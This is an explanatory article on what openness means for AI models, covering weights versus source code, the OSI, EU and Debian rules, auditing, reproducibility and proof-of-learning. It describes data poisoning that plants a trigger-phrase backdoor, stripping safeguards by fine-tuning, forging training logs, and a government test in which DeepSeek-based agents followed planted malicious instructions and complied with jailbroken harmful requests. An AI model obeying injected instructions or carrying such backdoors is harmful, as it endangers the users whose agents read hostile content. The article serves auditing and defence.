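People can modify a model's weights without being able to read them, whereas a programmer who can modify source code can usually also read it. Someone who fine-tunes a model on song lyrics doesn't need to know what any weight does, because the training program calculates the changes. Nobel and colleagues note that a determined attacker can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200, also without having to understand how they work.

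The tick-tock network is easy to fix by hand, since swapping the 3s and 1s in one table is enough, but nobody knows which of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion numbers to edit to repair a specific fault. Mo Zhou, a developer of the widely used Linux version Debian, planned to use a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, to put a backdoor into a toy model. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (Zhou, 2025), he asked how people who regard weights as source code would fix the model by editing its matrices.

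Training data, by contrast, is readable but doesn't state the procedure that the network will learn. The network that adds by rotating learned from a list of sums such as 100 + 50 = 37, which contains nothing about circles or frequencies. Even someone with the complete list would have had to analyse the weights to discover that the network used them. Schneier's comparison fails here because the source code of an ordinary program does state its procedure.

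Training data helps an auditor. In a reply on Debian's mailing list, Allbery (2025) wants source code to be auditable and to show how a program was built, which weights don't do. He expects tampering to be hard to find even in training data, but says having the data at least makes a search possible.

### What three sets of rules require

The OSI, the European Union and Debian have each had to decide what an open model must include:

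| Part | OSI definition | EU exemption | Debian's Proposal A (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | required | required | required |
| Code to run the model | required | information about architecture and use | not specified |
| Training code | required | not required | required |
| Training data | detailed description and list of sources | public summary | required |

Under the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition, developers must give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". They have to describe how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered all the data, including any they can't share. The OSI lets them withhold that data because it wants open source models to exist in fields such as medicine, where privacy laws often prohibit publishing the data. The same requirements apply to anything offered as "open source weights".

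The definition and the OSI's explanation of it don't quite agree. The definition requires developers to list publicly available training data and where to find it, while the explanation says they must share all the data they legally can. This matters to an auditor because, as the OSI admits, links to public data stop working over time. If a developer supplies only links, outsiders may be able to get less and less of the dataset.

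Volunteers testing the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met the requirements, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The OSI says these results are not certifications.

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

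Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it allows only research or excludes companies with too many users. Llama 3.2's licence, which Nobel and colleagues examined, excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it wouldn't qualify. But a model can qualify without published training data or training code, so the exemption doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check how a model was trained.

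### Debian's debate

Debian accepts only free software into the main section of its archive, and its guidelines require source code. In April 2025, Zhou proposed a formal statement that a model released without its original training data or training program doesn't meet these guidelines. According to the rationale Debian published with the proposal, treating fine-tuning as the only preferred form of modification excludes the people most able to make fundamental improvements to a model.

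In Debian's copy of the proposal, Zhou warns that almost no useful existing model could enter the main section. Zhou explains that a single programmer could once write a free text editor such as Emacs, but volunteers can't easily train a large model. Users could still download models from elsewhere.

Some developers wanted stricter rules. *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) would also have required model developers to obtain all training works legally and honour their licences. A message by Mahinovs (2025) mentions the simpler option of endorsing the OSI's definition. It also includes a test under which published weights are not the preferred form if the developer keeps a better one private, which would exclude many models.

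Under this test, weights could count as source if their developer no longer has the training data, because they would then be the best form anybody has. Allbery expected some developers to throw away old data because they would rather start again than reuse it. He still wouldn't accept their weights as source, because he thinks free software should offer more than equal footing with the original developer.

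Debian already distributes at least one package that would fail a strict test. In *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025) quotes Allbery, a former maintainer of the backgammon program gnubg, admitting that it comes with neural network weights that have no source code in this sense. Allbery hadn't given it much thought at the time.

Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that the community was "underprepared" to vote and that nobody knew which packages it would affect. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records a related vote on contributors' use of AI tools. The winning text makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit, but doesn't define what counts as source code for a model.

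### What each published part lets others check

**Weights** let outsiders check how a model performs by rerunning the developer's tests on a fixed version. They also allow tests that a chat service usually doesn't. Michaelov and colleagues describe a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher with the weights can measure whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If the researcher instead asks a chatbot which word fits better, its answer may not match the probabilities inside the model.

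**Inference code** lets an outsider check claims about the model's architecture, for example that it picks six experts per token or that later tokens can't affect earlier logits.

**Training code** lets others examine the training method. If a developer claims to have filtered medical records out of the training data, an outsider can run the published filter on sample records and count how many get through. But the code doesn't show that the developer used this filter, or used it with the same settings.

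**Training data** lets outsiders check what the model could have learned from. A high score on a test means little if the model was trained on the answers, and searching the data can reveal this, although it may miss reworded questions. Nobel and colleagues mention the theory that some models overuse the word "delve" because their data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders would need the data to test this theory.

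Searching for deliberate tampering is much harder. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. These documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text for their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase would be looking for a few hundred unusual documents among many millions.

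**Intermediate checkpoints** are copies of the weights saved during training. They let outsiders check when a model acquired an ability, as researchers did with the network that adds by rotating. The Open Source Initiative lists checkpoints as "nice to have" in an open source model, but they are often essential for research on training.

Models released with all five parts allow experiments that weights alone don't. EleutherAI's Pythia models, for example, come with 154 checkpoints each. The researchers repeated the last 7 per cent of training from a late checkpoint, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced the gender bias they measured. They could attribute the reduction to the pronouns because they had kept the rest of the training the same. With OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI offers a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's reply word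 for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the reply, but it often shows where the model could have learned it.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Publishing the training data, the training code and the weights doesn't show that the published data and code produced those weights. A developer could leave a few documents out of the published dataset, or train the model a little further in private. If an ordinary program has a reproducible build, a user can compile the source and check that the result is identical to the published program, but retraining a network rarely gives the same file.

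One reason is that training starts from random weights, and many different sets of weights compute the same function. In the tick-tock network, neurons A and B can change places:

| Table | Original | With the neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| `W1` | A: 1, −1; B: −1, 1 | A: −1, 1; B: 1, −1 |
| `W2` | tick: 3, 1; tock: 1, 3 | tick: 1, 3; tock: 3, 1 |

All eight numbers are different, but both versions give "tock" a probability of 88 per cent after "tick". Each block of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>9381</sup> orders without changing the function. Two training runs with different starting weights also usually produce final weights that differ by more than a reordering.

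A developer can remove this source of variation by publishing the starting weights and the order of the data. Rounding differences remain, and because each training step builds on the one before, a tiny difference in the first step can grow over the next hundred thousand steps. To get identical weights, a user generally needs the same hardware, the same software and kernels that always add numbers in the same order.

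The user also needs enough computing power. *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), a message from a Debian developer working on the program llama.cpp, says that rebuilding even fairly trivial models would take dozens of hours on a graphics processor. Debian's build machines are not equipped for that.

If the weights don't match exactly, the user can only compare how the two models behave. In a study of small Pythia models, researchers trained each of five sizes with nine more random seeds, and most runs developed in much the same way. Similar behaviour is good evidence that the published recipe works but poor evidence against tampering, because a clean copy and a backdoored original would give similar answers until somebody used the trigger.

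### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have looked for ways to verify a training run without repeating all of it. In proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer keeps a log:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the data and settings used in between.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training up to the next one.
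3. If the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints, the verifier accepts the log.

Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random. If the developer falsified 100 intervals, the verifier has a 65 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. The chance falls to 1 per cent if the developer falsified only one interval, which may be enough to plant a backdoor.

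Another weakness is that the verifier has to accept a "close enough" match to allow for rounding. Other researchers have used this tolerance to forge logs with less computation than honest training requires. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for the tolerance. In their method, the developer calculates each step with extra precision, rounds the result, and records which way to round in close cases. A verifier who follows these recorded choices gets exactly the same weights. The method worked across three kinds of NVIDIA graphics processor for a model the size of GPT-2, but the verifier has to repeat the training.

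A cryptographic proof would spare the verifier this work and could keep the data secret. A system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues built in 2024 took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. No one has yet demonstrated any method on a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

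Even a flawless proof would show only that certain data and code produced the weights. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the model, the proof would still be valid. Somebody still has to examine the data, which outsiders can't do if the dataset is secret.

### What a government evaluation examines

Most open-weight models come without their training data or training code, so official testers work with the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count access to the weights as a real benefit because people outside the company can compare its claims with what the model does. They also note that a developer can't take a release back. A government that finds a serious fault can warn users, but it can't remove the copies they have downloaded.

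In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app or website.

Some of the benchmarks measured ability in subjects such as programming and mathematics, and others measured security. In one test, AI agents came across malicious instructions while working on a task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the leading American models tested. In another, testers combined openly harmful requests with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, and the American models with 8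 per cent. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party.

For someone deciding whether to run the model, the first security result, on malicious instructions, matters more than the second, on jailbreaks. Malicious instructions in a web page or an email could harm an honest user whose agent reads them. Resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection once the weights are public, because a criminal can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

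All of these tests measure outputs. CAISI didn't report a search of the weights for hidden triggers, and it couldn't audit training data that DeepSeek had kept private. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones, so it would be valuable for independent groups to repeat the tests. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the public benchmarks on the same weights, but some of the 19 benchmarks are private, and outsiders can't check those results.
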